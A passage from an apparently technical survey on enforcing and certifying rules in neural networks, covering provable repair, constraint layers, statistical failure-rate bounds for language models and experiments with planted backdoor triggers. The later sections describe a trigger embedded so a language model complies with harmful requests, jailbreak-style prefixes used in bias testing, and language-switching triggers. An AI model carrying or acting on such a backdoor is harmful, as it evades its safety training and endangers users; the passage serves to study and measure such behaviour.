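| MNIST (digits) | 88,010 | 100 lines from a clear digit to a foggy one | accuracy on foggy digits rose from 19.5% to 62.4% | 2.4 points | 10 min 56 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft) | 13,350 | 10 flat slices of a safety rule's premise region | 5,176 of 5,466 other counterexamples fixed | none in 5,466 tests | 21 s |

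Every successful repair satisfied its specification completely, as the method guarantees. For the 752 photographs, repair succeeded in seven of the ten layers tried. The method proved that no repair existed for two of the other layers, and it ran out of time on the remaining one.

The MNIST repair covers every degree of fog along each of the 100 lines, which the method reduced to 16,024 key points. It also improved accuracy on other foggy digits, which a wrapper limited to those lines would not have done. Ordinary fine-tuning on sampled points improved that accuracy more. With the better of two learning rates, it took under two seconds and raised accuracy on foggy digits by 60 points, to 79.5%. Accuracy on clear digits fell by 3.2 points at that rate and by 31.4 points at the other. Fine-tuning gave no guarantee for the points between its samples, but in this case it generalised better than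 the repair that did.

The ACAS Xu result shows that a guarantee can cover much less than the rule. The premise region has five dimensions, but the tool that finds the linear pieces could handle only two on a network of this size. Sotoudeh and Thakur therefore repaired the network on ten randomly chosen planes through the region. An input drawn at random from the full region has zero probability of lying on any of these planes. After the repair, 290 known counterexamples remained, so the rule was still false.

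The number of corners becomes a problem as the number of free inputs grows. A box with five free inputs has 32 corners, but the patch rule's box has at least 2⁷⁸⁰, even before the network divides it into pieces. *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao, Nawas and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for two channels, so the repaired network keeps its ordinary form. But its method also describes a region by its corners, so the patch rule's premise is no easier to handle.

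### Patches for one linear region

Even a small change to one weight can alter a network's outputs on inputs far from those where the rule fails. In *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, Fu and Li (2021) therefore leave the original weights unchanged and add a small patch network for each linear region where the rule fails.

Their example has two inputs between 0 and 1, and a rule that the output must lie between 0 and 2. The network is

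f(x) = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂)

At (0.9, 0.9) it outputs 2.6. The rule fails only in the region where both neurons are on, and f equals 3x₁ + x₂ − 1 there. The corners of this region are (0.2, 0.4), (0.5, 1), (1, 1) and (1, 0), where f equals 0, 1.5, 3 and 2.

The patch adds a linear correction p(x) that brings every corner into range while keeping the largest correction as small as possible. One solution is p(x) = 0.25 − 1.25x₁, which changes the four outputs to 0, 1.125, 2 and 1. Its largest correction is 1, the smallest possible, because the output of 3 has to fall to 2. The correction printed in the paper, −0.5x₁ − 0.5x₂, also keeps the outputs within the upper limit, but it lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) to −0.3, which is below the lower limit. This looks like an error in the example rather than the method, since the method requires checking both limits.

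To keep the correction local, Fu and Li combine it with a "support network" that outputs 1 inside the region and falls to 0 just outside. In the example, the correction is off once any of the region's inequalities fails by 0.1. This works much like a wrapper built from neurons, with a narrow ramp instead of a sharp edge. The ramp keeps the output continuous, but it slightly changes the outputs for inputs just outside the region. Fu and Li prove that these changes don't cause violations in a neighbouring region where the rule held before.

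The method can also solve an equivalent linear program instead of listing corners, so having many inputs isn't an obstacle in itself. The difficulty is the number of patches, because each covers one linear region and a wide premise region can contain exponentially many linear regions.

### Patches for a chosen neighbourhood

In *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) attach patches to regions the user chooses, mostly neighbourhoods of given images. An "indicator" outside the network tests whether an input is within distance r of one of these images. If it is, the repaired model adds the output of that image's patch to the original scores.

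While the patch is being trained, a verifier calculates linear bounds on how far each wrong label's score could exceed the right label's anywhere in the neighbourhood. The training loss is the sum of the positive bounds. Because the bounds cover the whole neighbourhood, a loss of zero proves that the rule holds throughout it. If training gets stuck, the algorithm splits the neighbourhood and continues with the parts.

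Chi and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST networks that misclassified slightly altered images. The table shows the results for 500 images, a small network and a radius of 0.05. "Resist new attacks" is the share of neighbourhoods where a standard set of attacks found no failure after the repair.

| Method | Given images fixed | Resist new attacks | Accuracy lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
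| Two-channel repair | 100% | 0% | 56.1 points | 1,358 s |
| Patches for linear regions | 100% | 0% | 0.0 points | 3,812 s |
| Patches for neighbourhoods | 100% | 100% | 0.0 points | 237 s |

The first two methods' guarantees held for the inputs they were given, but the rest of each neighbourhood was as vulnerable as before. With 1,000 images, the linear-region method exceeded its time or memory limit, while the neighbourhood method finished in 757 seconds.

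However, a wrapper would work just as well in these neighbourhoods. The indicator already identifies which image the input is close to, and the user knows that image's label, so the program could return the label. The patches are useful only if they help with other images.

Chi and colleagues report that they do. For an image outside the chosen neighbourhoods, the model uses all patches trained for the label that the original network gives it. Two larger networks for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, classified 93.4% and 88.3% of test images correctly under attack, the same as without it. But the defence picks the patches using the unaltered image and keeps them during the attack. A deployed network would receive only the altered image, which the original network may already mislabel. Chi and colleagues suggest using a separate method to detect such images and recover the right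 label, so the reported accuracy under attack depends on a step that the patches don't perform.

The repair also has no provable guarantee for the larger networks, as Chi and colleagues acknowledge. Bounds computed through many layers become too loose, so the patches work on the outputs of a late layer, and the algorithm estimates the range of those outputs from sampled attacks.

The method's best result for a real rule is on ACAS Xu. It repaired one safety property in all 35 networks that violated it, taking 21 seconds on average, without changing any labels on 5,000 test inputs. Two-channel repair changed 88.8% of these labels on average. The linear-region patches changed 85.1%, which is surprising for a method with a locality guarantee. This may be because the repaired regions and their ramps covered much of the five-dimensional test area.

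### Provable edits to larger networks

More recent work again changes the original weights, but uses bounds instead of corners. The verifiers described earlier compute linear bounds for fixed weights. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks Using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, compute bounds as functions of the new weights, so an optimiser can search for weights whose bounds prove the rule. The input region and the permitted outputs can both be polytopes.

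They used this method to repair violated properties from the verification competition and to make image classifiers and a BERT sentiment classifier locally robust. BERT is a language model, so provable editing now extends beyond small image and control networks. But local robustness covers only a neighbourhood of one text's numerical representation, not every sentence that expresses a given premise.

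A follow-up, *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks* (Tao and Thakur, 2025), includes much newer language models, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, but enforces a different kind of property. It constrains the network's gradients, which measure how strongly each input feature affects the output. An edit can guarantee that a word has little influence at a given input without guaranteeing which answer the model gives.

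### Moving an output to the nearest permitted one

Repair has to succeed before it gives any guarantee. A constraint layer gives one from the start of training, because it corrects whatever the rest of the network outputs. Let f(x) be the uncorrected output, and let the rule require a(x)·y ≤ b(x), where a(x) and b(x) may depend on the input. The nearest permitted output is

y = f(x) − a(x) · ReLU(a(x)·f(x) − b(x)) / ‖a(x)‖²

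The ReLU measures the violation. If there is none, the output stays as it is.

Min and Azizan give an example with two outputs, in which the first must be at least x times the second. This corresponds to a(x) = (−1, x) and b(x) = 0. Suppose x = 1 and the network outputs (3, 5). The violation is −3 + 5 = 2 and ‖a‖² is 2, so the layer subtracts (−1, 1) and returns (4, 4). If x were 0.5, the first output would only need to be at least 2.5, and (3, 5) would pass unchanged.

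The layer applies during training as well as afterwards, so gradient descent adjusts the weights to improve the corrected output. HardNet extends the formula to several constraints at once. Min and Azizan also prove that a large enough network with this layer can still approximate any continuous function that satisfies the constraints.

A layer of this kind can enforce the patch rule. Let s₈ be the score for 8, sₖ the score for another digit and dist(x, R) the distance from x to the premise region. Then require

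sₖ − s₈ ≤ −δ + K · dist(x, R), for each of the nine other digits

with a small margin δ and a large constant K. On R the distance is zero, so 8 leads by at least δ. Farther away, the right-hand side is too large to matter. But the layer has to compute the distance to R, which takes the same knowledge of the premise as a wrapper. For a rule that prescribes one label, the layer is a more complicated wrapper with a soft edge. Its advantage is in rules that leave several outputs open.

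### Rules with many parts, alternatives or curves

HardNet's direct formula handles only linear constraints, which must be independent of one another and no more numerous than the outputs. Min and Azizan also outline a version for convex constraints, meaning that any average of two permitted outputs is also permitted, but it has to run an optimisation solver for each input. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to any number of linear constraints without needing such a solver. *ShardNet* (Chung and Kousik, 2026) extends it to constraints that offer alternatives, and *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) to curved constraints.

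| Layer | Conclusions it can express | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| HardNet (direct formula) | a limited number of independent linear conditions that must all hold | exact |
| CAffNet | any number of linear conditions that must all hold | exact |
| ShardNet | at least one of several lists of linear conditions must hold | exact |
| HardNet++ | nonlinear equations and inequalities that must all hold | up to a tolerance |

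"Exact" ignores rounding and assumes that some output satisfies the constraints for every input, which isn't the case when rules conflict.

HardNet's formula needs the constraints to be independent. For example, a single output y might have to satisfy both y ≥ 1 and y ≥ 2. If the network outputs 0, the constraints require corrections of 1 and 2. The formula averages them and returns 1.5, which breaks the second constraint. One could delete y ≥ 1 here, but when the bounds depend on the input, the redundant constraint may differ from input to input.

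CAffNet finds a candidate output for every combination of constraints that contains no more constraints than there are outputs. It discards candidates that break any constraint and keeps the nearest of the rest. In the example, the candidates are 1 and 2, and CAffNet returns 2 because only 2 satisfies both constraints. A second trained component can also move a candidate along the boundary to a point that serves the task better.

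Trying all the combinations takes a lot of computation. One of Zhao and colleagues' tests has five outputs, five inequalities and three equations. Counting each equation as two inequalities gives 1,023 combinations. CAffNet satisfied every constraint on 1,000 test inputs but took 1.3 seconds, compared with 0.002 seconds for HardNet and 26 seconds for a conventional solver. HardNet broke almost all the equations, by at most 0.014 on average over five runs. This test is unfair to HardNet because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose problems with more constraints than it supports.

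Zhao and colleagues' robot experiment gives some evidence for building the rule in before training. The robot has to reach a goal without hitting three obstacles. With CAffNet in place during training, it came close to the goal without a collision. When they added the same projection to a network trained without it, the robot still obeyed the rule but got stuck near an obstacle and never reached the goal. Min and Azizan describe this weakness of wrappers, though a single demonstration isn't enough to tell how common it is.

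CAffNet can't express the rule against advising "clear of conflict", which requires at least one of the four turns to score higher. Averaging two permitted sets of scores can give a forbidden one, so the permitted outputs don't form a single convex region. ShardNet treats them as a union of regions, one per turn. A classifier network estimates which region is nearest, and the layer then moves the output into it.

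The guarantee holds even when the classifier chooses poorly, because every region it can pick is permitted and a separate check rules out empty ones. A poor choice can only make the output worse for the task. In Chung and Kousik's experiments, controllers for a double integrator, a simple model of an object pushed along a line, stayed safe from every starting state in the verified sets. Those sets must be found separately. The layer can keep a system inside a region only if there is always a permitted action that does so, and Chung and Kousik say this condition is hard enough to meet that their method is limited to simple systems in practice.

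HardNet++ can handle curved constraints, but it satisfies them only approximately. It replaces each constraint with a straight-line approximation at the current output, takes a step towards satisfying it, and repeats. For the constraint y² ≤ 1 and an initial output of 2, full steps give 1.25, 1.025 and 1.0003, approaching 1 but never reaching the permitted range. HardNet++ shortens each step slightly because full steps can get stuck when several constraints interact.

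Goertzen and colleagues prove that the violation shrinks by at least a fixed factor per step if the constraints are smooth enough and the shortening is strong enough. In their test, a network planned ten moves for a vehicle near an obstacle, subject to 80 constraints. After 500 correction steps, the largest remaining violations over 100 starting positions were 0.058 for the equations of motion and 0.006 for the obstacle.

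A layer with a tolerance can still guarantee that a rule fires. If the rule requires a label to lead by more than 0, the layer can aim for a lead of 0.1, so a remaining error of 0.01 doesn't break the rule. This doesn't work for an equation, because any error breaks it. Even for labels, 500 steps guarantee firing only if someone can bound the remaining error, and the theorem's bound depends on constants that are hard to determine for a real network. A program can instead measure the violation after each correction and return a safe default if the violation is too large, but that program is again a wrapper.

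## Estimating the firing rate from samples

Sampling requires only the ability to run the model and a way to generate inputs that satisfy the rule's premise. It doesn't require access to the weights, as verifiers do, or a premise that a program can compute, as wrappers and constraint layers do. A tester draws such inputs at random, counts how often the rule fires, and uses the count to estimate how often it would fire on the rest.

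### What a clean test supports

Let p be the failure rate, the probability that the rule doesn't fire on an input drawn at random from a stated distribution over the premise region. The firing rate is 1 − p, and the probability that the rule fires on all of n independent draws is (1 − p)ⁿ.

To get an upper bound on p with 95% confidence, we look for the failure rate at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

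(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For large n this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table gives the bound for several values of n, most of them from the experiments on tree ensembles.

| Clean tests | Where the number comes from | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | Iris test set | 7.6% |
| 171 | Breast Cancer test set | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | MNIST test set | 0.03% |
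| 50,000 | random inputs near one training example | 0.006% |
| 3 billion | needed to support one failure in a billion | 0.0000001% |

So a perfect score on Iris is by itself compatible with a rule that fails on one new flower in 14. This hardly matters for the trees, because checking their paths gives a proof, but a neural network with the same score would have no such proof.

The 95% describes how often the method gives a correct bound, not the probability that p lies below the bound in a particular case. Suppose someone runs 38 tests on each of 1,000 models that fail on 10% of inputs. About 18 models will pass every test, and the bound of 7.6% will be wrong for all of them.

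Supporting a claim of a very low failure rate takes many tests, and lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. Three billion tests would take about five weeks at a thousand runs per second, which is feasible for a small classifier, but 95 years for a language model that produces one answer per second.

The bound doesn't depend on the size of the premise region, so ten thousand draws without a failure give the same bound for a region of 256⁷⁸⁰ images as for one of a million. This is the main advantage of sampling over proof, but the bound doesn't show where any remaining failures are.

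### When some tests fail

The usual method for a test with failures is the Clopper-Pearson interval, from 1934. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, give its equations. If x of n independent tests fail, the ends of a 95% interval, p₁ and p₂, satisfy

Pr(x or more failures, if p = p₁) = 0.025

Pr(x or fewer failures, if p = p₂) = 0.025

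where the number of failures follows the binomial distribution. The interval leaves out rates so low that this many failures would be surprising, and rates so high that this few would be.

Take a network that misses one converted image out of 10,000. The equations become

1 − (1 − p₁)^10,000 = 0.025

(1 − p₂)^10,000 + 10,000 · p₂ · (1 − p₂)^9,999 = 0.025

The solutions are p₁ = 0.00025% and p₂ = 0.056%, so the failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

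The single failure raises the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate from 0.030% to 0.047%. The estimate has barely changed, but the network now fails the verifiability criterion.

Most published certificates for language models use the two-sided version even when no sample fails. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1 − 0.025^(1/n), or about 3.7/n. The highest success rate that a test can certify is therefore about 93% with 50 samples and 98.5% with 250.

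### What the calculation assumes

The samples have to be independent. If a tester makes ten nearly identical crops of each of 1,000 images, the crops from each image will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the 10,000 tests provide only as much information as 1,000, and observing no failures supports an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate instead of 0.03%.

The model, its prompt format and any random sampling settings must also stay fixed. The certificate is no longer valid if a provider updates the model under the same name. It is also invalid if a developer finds failures, retrains the model on them and reruns the same tests, because passing those tests then partly reflects how well the model learned the test inputs.

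Choosing among models after seeing their scores causes a similar problem, but it can be corrected. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) lets a model answer alone when its stated confidence exceeds a threshold and passes other questions to a person. Shen uses the same 200 questions to choose the threshold and to bound the error rate, so the method divides the permitted 5% chance that the bound fails by the number of candidate thresholds. The same correction would apply to someone who embeds a rule in 20 ways and keeps the network with the best score. A clean test would then support a bound of about 6/n instead of 3/n.

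Shen tried this with two sets of questions on eleven models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. None of the 22 combinations of model and question set was certified to have an error rate of at most 10%. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Qwen2.5-14B was wrong on only 8.1% of the test questions it answered. It seems to have missed certification at least partly because the sample was small.

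The assumption about the distribution is the hardest to check. Converted test inputs are also drawn from a distribution, but they lie mostly on the edge of the premise region, so a bound from them doesn't cover the interior. A bound can apply to a different distribution if the difference between the two is limited. For example, if no input is more than ten times as likely in use as in testing, the failure rate in use is at most ten times the rate in testing. There is no such factor between patched digits and patched noise, because a test on digits almost never draws noise.

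### Inputs that someone chooses

A bound estimated from random inputs doesn't limit the failure rate when an attacker chooses the inputs. Suppose a rule fails on one input in 100,000. A test with 50,000 random inputs has a 61% chance of finding no failures, which would give a correct upper bound of 0.006% on the failure rate for random inputs. But an attacker who finds one failing input can submit it every time, making the failure rate in use 100%.

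Such an input is harder to find for some models than for others, and random tests provide little information about this difficulty. The drone controller mentioned earlier, for example, passed all the random tests but failed some of the adversarial ones.

Language models show the same gap even for a single prompt. They usually choose each token (a word or part of one) at random from a computed distribution, so a model can succeed on a prompt once and fail on it the next time. Nazeri and colleagues compared sampling with a directed search on this problem, counting a harmful response as a failure.

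Their search builds a tree of possible responses one token at a time. It favours branches that are probable and whose internal activations resemble those of harmful responses. Whenever a branch becomes harmful, the search adds that branch's exact probability to a running total. The counted branches don't overlap, so the total is a lower bound on the true failure rate. The bound needs no confidence level and holds even if the search was badly guided.

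In 40 settings with two open models, sampling found no harmful response within a budget of 1,000 tokens. With the same budget, the search proved that the failure rate was above zero in 38 of the 40. In one setting, sampling gave an upper bound of 10%, which corresponds to about 35 harmless responses, and the search proved a lower bound of 1.34 in a million. If that were the true rate, a tester would need more than two million responses for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

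### Certificates for reading comprehension

Applying these intervals to language models requires a distribution of prompts to sample from. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2026) builds such distributions from knowledge graphs. The figures below come from the April 2025 revision of an earlier version of the study, *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024).

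One of the two graphs is Wikidata5m, which has five million entities from Wikipedia, each with a short text and a list of alternative names. Every distribution starts from one fixed entity, and a program generates a prompt as follows:

1. Choose a path length of two to five entities, then a random path of that length.
2. Turn the path into a question, with a random choice among the names of the entities and relations. One example asks for the birth date of the actor who played Chandler Bing.
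3. Add the texts about the entities on the path, which contain the facts needed for the answer.
4. Add two worked examples and a list of possible answers, one of them right.

A simple text match then checks whether the model chose the right option. The other graph, PrimeKG, covers medicine. Its distributions fix a pattern of relations, such as "a drug that treats one disease but should be avoided with another", and vary the drugs and diseases.

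The study compares plain prompts with noisy ones. Noisy prompts present their passages in random order and include distractors, which are passages about entities that match one step of the question but don't lead to the answer. Synonyms vary in both kinds of prompt.

Chaudhary and colleagues sampled 250 prompts from each of 50 distributions from Wikidata5m and nine from PrimeKG. An average Wikidata5m distribution contains about 3 × 10¹⁵ possible questions, too many to test them all. The table shows the 95% bounds on the probability of a correct answer, averaged over the distributions, for some of the models. The models all date from 2024 or earlier.

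| Model | Wikidata5m, plain | Wikidata5m, noisy | PrimeKG, plain | PrimeKG, noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.80–0.89 | 0.64–0.75 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.92–0.98 |
| GPT-4o | 0.80–0.89 | 0.62–0.74 | 0.97–1.00 | 0.85–0.95 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.72–0.83 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.96–0.99 | 0.89–0.96 |
| Phi-3 (14 billion parameters) | 0.54–0.66 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.93–0.98 | 0.75–0.85 |
| Llama (11 billion) | 0.50–0.63 | 0.33–0.45 | 0.91–0.97 | 0.84–0.92 |
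| Llama (1 billion) | 0.30–0.41 | 0.22–0.33 | 0.43–0.56 | 0.39–0.52 |

Noise lowered the bounds for every model. On Wikidata5m, the ranges with and without noise didn't overlap for any model except the smallest. On PrimeKG, several pairs of ranges overlapped, including those of Gemini 1.5 Pro, although Chaudhary and colleagues describe the separation as consistent. Distractors and random order were always added together, so these figures don't show how much each contributed.

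The study also tested each model on a fixed set of questions without noise. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 0.87 on Wikidata5m, inside its range for plain prompts but well above its range for noisy ones. Chaudhary and colleagues take such results as a sign that fixed benchmarks inflate performance. But the comparison mostly shows that the questions were easier, since the models would presumably have scored lower on a fixed test with distractors too.

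A 95% confidence interval misses the true rate at most 5% of the time, so we might expect up to two or three misses among 50 such intervals. Clopper-Pearson intervals tend to be conservative. When Chaudhary and colleagues simulated 1,000 intervals for each of ten known success rates, the share containing the true rate was almost always above 95%.

The study's prompts supply the facts, so its certificates measure how well a model finds and combines information it has just been given, not how well it recalls facts from its weights. A model may still remember the actor's birth date and ignore the passage, so the certificates don't rule out recall. To certify an embedded fact, one could generate questions the same way but leave out the passages.

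The prompt format also affects the result. Asking the 3-billion-parameter Phi-3 to reason step by step raised its bounds on plain prompts from 0.34–0.46 to 0.45–0.57. Without that instruction, the model's bounds on plain Wikidata5m prompts in the main results were higher, at 0.50–0.61, probably because the questions were different. Each range applies only to one combination of model, prompt format and distribution.

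### A language for specifying the distribution

Small programming mistakes can break the assumptions behind a confidence interval. For example, a program might reuse a saved answer, so the tests are no longer independent. *Lumos* (Chaudhary, Jain and colleagues, 2025) introduces a programming language designed to prevent some of these mistakes. A Lumos program specifies the confidence level, the number of samples and the type of interval, followed by instructions for generating and marking one test. Lumos runs these instructions repeatedly, each time from the same starting state and with fresh random numbers.

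Runs may not be independent when a program calls outside tools, such as another language model that grades the answers. Chaudhary and colleagues therefore require these tools to keep no memory between runs and to behave the same way throughout.

Lumos was used to test two vision-language models, which answer questions about images, on driving scenes. For the braking test, the program randomly places a barrier in front of the car or leaves the road clear. A simulator draws the scene, the model outputs whether the car needs to stop, and the program checks that answer against whether it placed a barrier. Each result comes from 200 scenes.

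The weather made a large difference. When asked whether a right turn was possible, Qwen2-VL had a certified success rate of 0.78 to 0.88 in clear weather. In heavy rain, it answered only 12 of 200 questions correctly, a range of 0.03 to 0.10. On the braking test, however, rain raised its range from 0.49–0.61 to 0.79–0.90.

The two tests reward different answers. In the first, a right turn is always possible, so a model that becomes more cautious in the rain and answers no will score badly. *Lumos* presents the result as a critical safety failure, although refusing a permitted turn is usually less dangerous than driving into a barrier. A model that always answered yes would have scored 100% on this test, so it has the same weakness as measuring firing without selectivity.

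### Must certificates for language models be quantitative?

In *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue that certificates for language models "must be quantitative" because prompts are so varied that some will always produce a biased response, and adversarial attacks regularly find them. Every model would therefore fail a yes-or-no certificate, so it is more useful to measure how often a model gives biased responses.

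Their own experiments give this argument some support. They tested pairs of prompts that differ only in a demographic group, such as the gender of the person described, and counted a success when the responses showed no bias. They put a random prefix before each pair and used 50 samples per certificate. Some prefixes were meaningless strings, and others were random variations on instructions known to get around safety training.

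With one such instruction left unmodified, GPT-4 gave unbiased responses 99.9% of the time on prompts about professions. With random variations of the instruction, the certified range for this rate was only 80% to 96%. Testing these variations revealed a weakness that the fixed test had missed. Reporting only "no" would have hidden the difference between GPT-4 and much worse models.

Whether failures are inevitable depends on the property, however. They are close to inevitable for something as broad as bias in free text, but a wrapper can enforce a rule such as "if the prompt contains this exact string, output this exact reply" on every prompt. For such a rule, a universal guarantee is possible and more useful than a percentage. If a rule's premise is about the prompt's meaning, a quantitative certificate is a reasonable substitute as long as no one is choosing prompts to cause a failure.

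The bias study shows how much the choice of prefixes matters. On the same prompts about professions, Mistral-7B had a certified range of 0.92 to 1.00 with meaningless prefixes and 0.22 to 0.42 with the varied instructions. Both certificates are valid, but Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge that they describe average behaviour under the chosen prefixes, not the worst case. Neither certificate therefore bounds the failure rate against an attacker.

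Marking can introduce more error than sampling. The program that detected bias in these responses agreed with human judgements in 76% of cases. If it disagreed equally often on the certified prompts, a range starting at 0.93 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 0.69 by human standards. More samples wouldn't fix this, because they would only give a more precise estimate of the rate as marked by the program. Rules that require a fixed label or string avoid the problem, since a program can mark those answers exactly.

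A quantitative certificate also doesn't have to rely on sampling alone. One experiment in *Lumos* uses Beaver, a verifier that computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the probability that a model's response to one prompt satisfies a property. Chaudhary and colleagues applied Beaver to 50 random prompts at a time and used statistics only to extend the result to the whole distribution of prompts. This experiment goes further than black-box statistical certification, which *Lumos* calls the strongest guarantee attainable for deployed models.

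The property was that the model doesn't reveal a private email address. Averaged over ten distributions, the bounds were 0.52 to 0.76 for Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters and 0.39 to 0.90 for Llama 3.2 with 3 billion. When the researchers sampled one response per prompt with the models' default settings, the range was 0.94 to 0.99 for both models. Beaver's bounds cover all the responses a model could generate, including some that the default settings make rare or exclude. The higher range therefore applies only while the model runs with those settings.

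## Experiments with planted triggers

Planted triggers make both firing and selectivity easy to measure. The experimenter knows the rule, so a program can insert the trigger into any ordinary input. The required output is usually one the model would almost never give otherwise. The experimenter can also insert near misses, such as the trigger words in the wrong order, and count how often the rule fires on them.

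A thorough experiment tests the model before and after embedding, each time with and without the trigger. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) did this in *BADENGRAM* with Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a language model with 176 billion parameters. They embedded the rule that the model should comply with harmful requests if the prompt contains a certain meaningless string. The table shows how often the model complied with 115 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful prompts.

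| | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Before embedding | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| After embedding | 0.9% | 47.8% |

The 3.5% rate shows that the string has little effect on a model that hasn't learned the rule, and the 0.9% rate shows that the altered model still refuses when the string is absent. The rule fires on fewer than half of the inputs it covers, so it falls far short of the verifiability criterion, although the effect is clearly not due to chance. For a separately trained copy tested on 50 requests from another collection, AdvBench, the rates were 64% with the trigger and zero without it. Zero false firings in 50 prompts is still compatible with a true rate of up to 5.8%. Automatic marking added little error, since a human reviewer disagreed with the automatic judge on only two of the 165 triggered answers.

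### How exact must the match be?

Fogel and colleagues also trained a small language-model-like network, with 14.2 million parameters, on an artificial task of choosing one of five tools. A six-token trigger fired 96.6% of the time, averaged over three training runs. On otherwise identical inputs without the trigger, the network gave the trigger's answer 0.1% of the time. Shifted copies of the trigger fired about 94% to 95% of the time, and the first five tokens alone fired 79.8% of the time. Reversing or permuting the tokens reduced the rate to about 0.1%, no higher than without the trigger.

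This pattern may arise because the network looks up short runs of consecutive tokens in a memory table. If the runs are two tokens long, the trigger contains five pairs. A shifted copy keeps all five and a five-token prefix keeps four, but a reversed copy keeps none, and a random permutation keeps fewer than one on average. The firing rates fall in the same order. Token order might matter less in a language model without such a table.

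Li, Han and colleagues (2026) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*. They tested three types of trigger in two chat models, Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, each with about 7 billion parameters. They report that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly matters and that words other than the trigger also set off the behaviour.

The claim about position agrees with the result for shifted copies, but Li and colleagues' counts support it only in part. One of their triggers, VPI, fired in Llama 2 on 33 of 50 prompts when it came at the start and on 9 of 50 when it came at the end. The 95% intervals are 51% to 79% and 9% to 31%, so the difference is not negligible. With 50 prompts per test, most of the other differences could be noise.

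Li and colleagues generated ten alternative words per trigger with splitting rules based on syllables or character counts, so the alternatives probably share pieces with the original trigger. If so, the closest comparison in the small network is the five-token prefix, which also fired most of the time. We can't infer much about unrelated words from either result.

The two studies also used different criteria for firing. The small network had to choose one particular tool out of five, and its training penalised that choice when the trigger was absent. Li and colleagues counted any response to a harmful question that another language model judged to be a real answer. A chat model that had become more willing to answer harmful questions would pass this test with any word in the prompt. To tell a broad trigger from weakened refusals, we would need the same altered model's answer rate with an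 unrelated word or no added word. Differences in design could therefore explain most of the disagreement, and I would not read the second study as evidence that triggers in language models are generally broad.

### A harmless trigger in a larger model

Gaperon is a family of English-French language models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Its developers planted two harmless triggers for research, each made of three Latin words. One trigger makes the model continue an English text in French, and the other makes it continue in German. Language-detection software can check whether a trigger worked, and researchers can study the triggers without producing harmful text.

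In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) tested all six orders of the French trigger's words in the 8-billion-parameter model.

| Order of the three words | Firing rate |
|---|---|
| As planted (1, 2, 3) | 98.9% |
| Four other orders | 96.2% to 96.6% |
| Fully reversed (3, 2, 1) | 69.8% |

The result was very different when they scrambled the nine tokens that make up the words. Here the model scored French words higher than English ones for the next word on 98% of prompts with the exact trigger and 12% of prompts with scrambled tokens. The 12% may overstate the effect of the scrambled tokens, because the typical score for those prompts was close to that for prompts with no trigger.

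Reversing the trigger's tokens in the small network gave a firing rate of about 0.1%, while reversing the trigger's three words in Gaperon gave 69.8%. Reversing words keeps the tokens inside each word in order, whereas reversing tokens changes the order throughout. The order of neighbouring tokens matters a great deal in both models, but the order of larger pieces can matter much less, as it does in Gaperon.

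The Gaperon trigger fails badly under the strict definition of selectivity, because the model learned a rule that covers at least four other phrases almost as well as the planted one. The retrained Iris tree similarly applied its rule to a much wider range of petal widths than intended. Testing only the exact trigger, or only ordinary text, would not have revealed the extra phrases.

Including a trigger in the training data doesn't ensure that a model learns it. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) report that triggers fired up to 99% of the time in Gaperon. They also ran preliminary tests on Apertus, another openly released model family, whose training data contained a trigger for answering in German. The released Apertus models did not respond to it reliably. Antoun and colleagues suggest the data contained too few examples, which is plausible but untested.

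### Looking inside the model

Output tests measure how often a rule fires. Experiments on a model's internal values can show where the model detects the trigger and which parts produce the response.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, used activation patching on all three Gaperon sizes. They ran each model once with the real trigger and once with a fake one made of other Latin words with the same number of tokens. They then copied internal values from the first run into the second, one layer at a time, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. The trigger became recognisable within the first 7.5% to 25% of the layers. In the largest model this took four to seven layers, about as many as in the smaller ones.

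They next looked at attention heads, the components that move information between positions in a text. For each model, they listed the ten heads that mattered most for the trigger and the ten that mattered most for continuing an ordinary French or German text in its own language. Between three and six heads appeared on both lists, whereas two random lists would typically share none. The models also relied on many of the same heads for Italian and Spanish, which have no triggers in Gaperon, so these heads seem to be part of how the models normally process language.

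Lasnier and colleagues conclude that the trigger "hijacks" this machinery instead of building its own. The overlap is partial, since four to seven of the ten trigger heads in each case were not on the language list. Disabling the shared heads made the models noticeably worse at predicting German text but hardly affected the two larger models in French. The researchers suggest that the large amount of French in the training data gave these models several ways to produce it. So a head can carry the trigger's signal without being necessary for the response.

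Kulumba and colleagues traced the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in more detail and found three stages:

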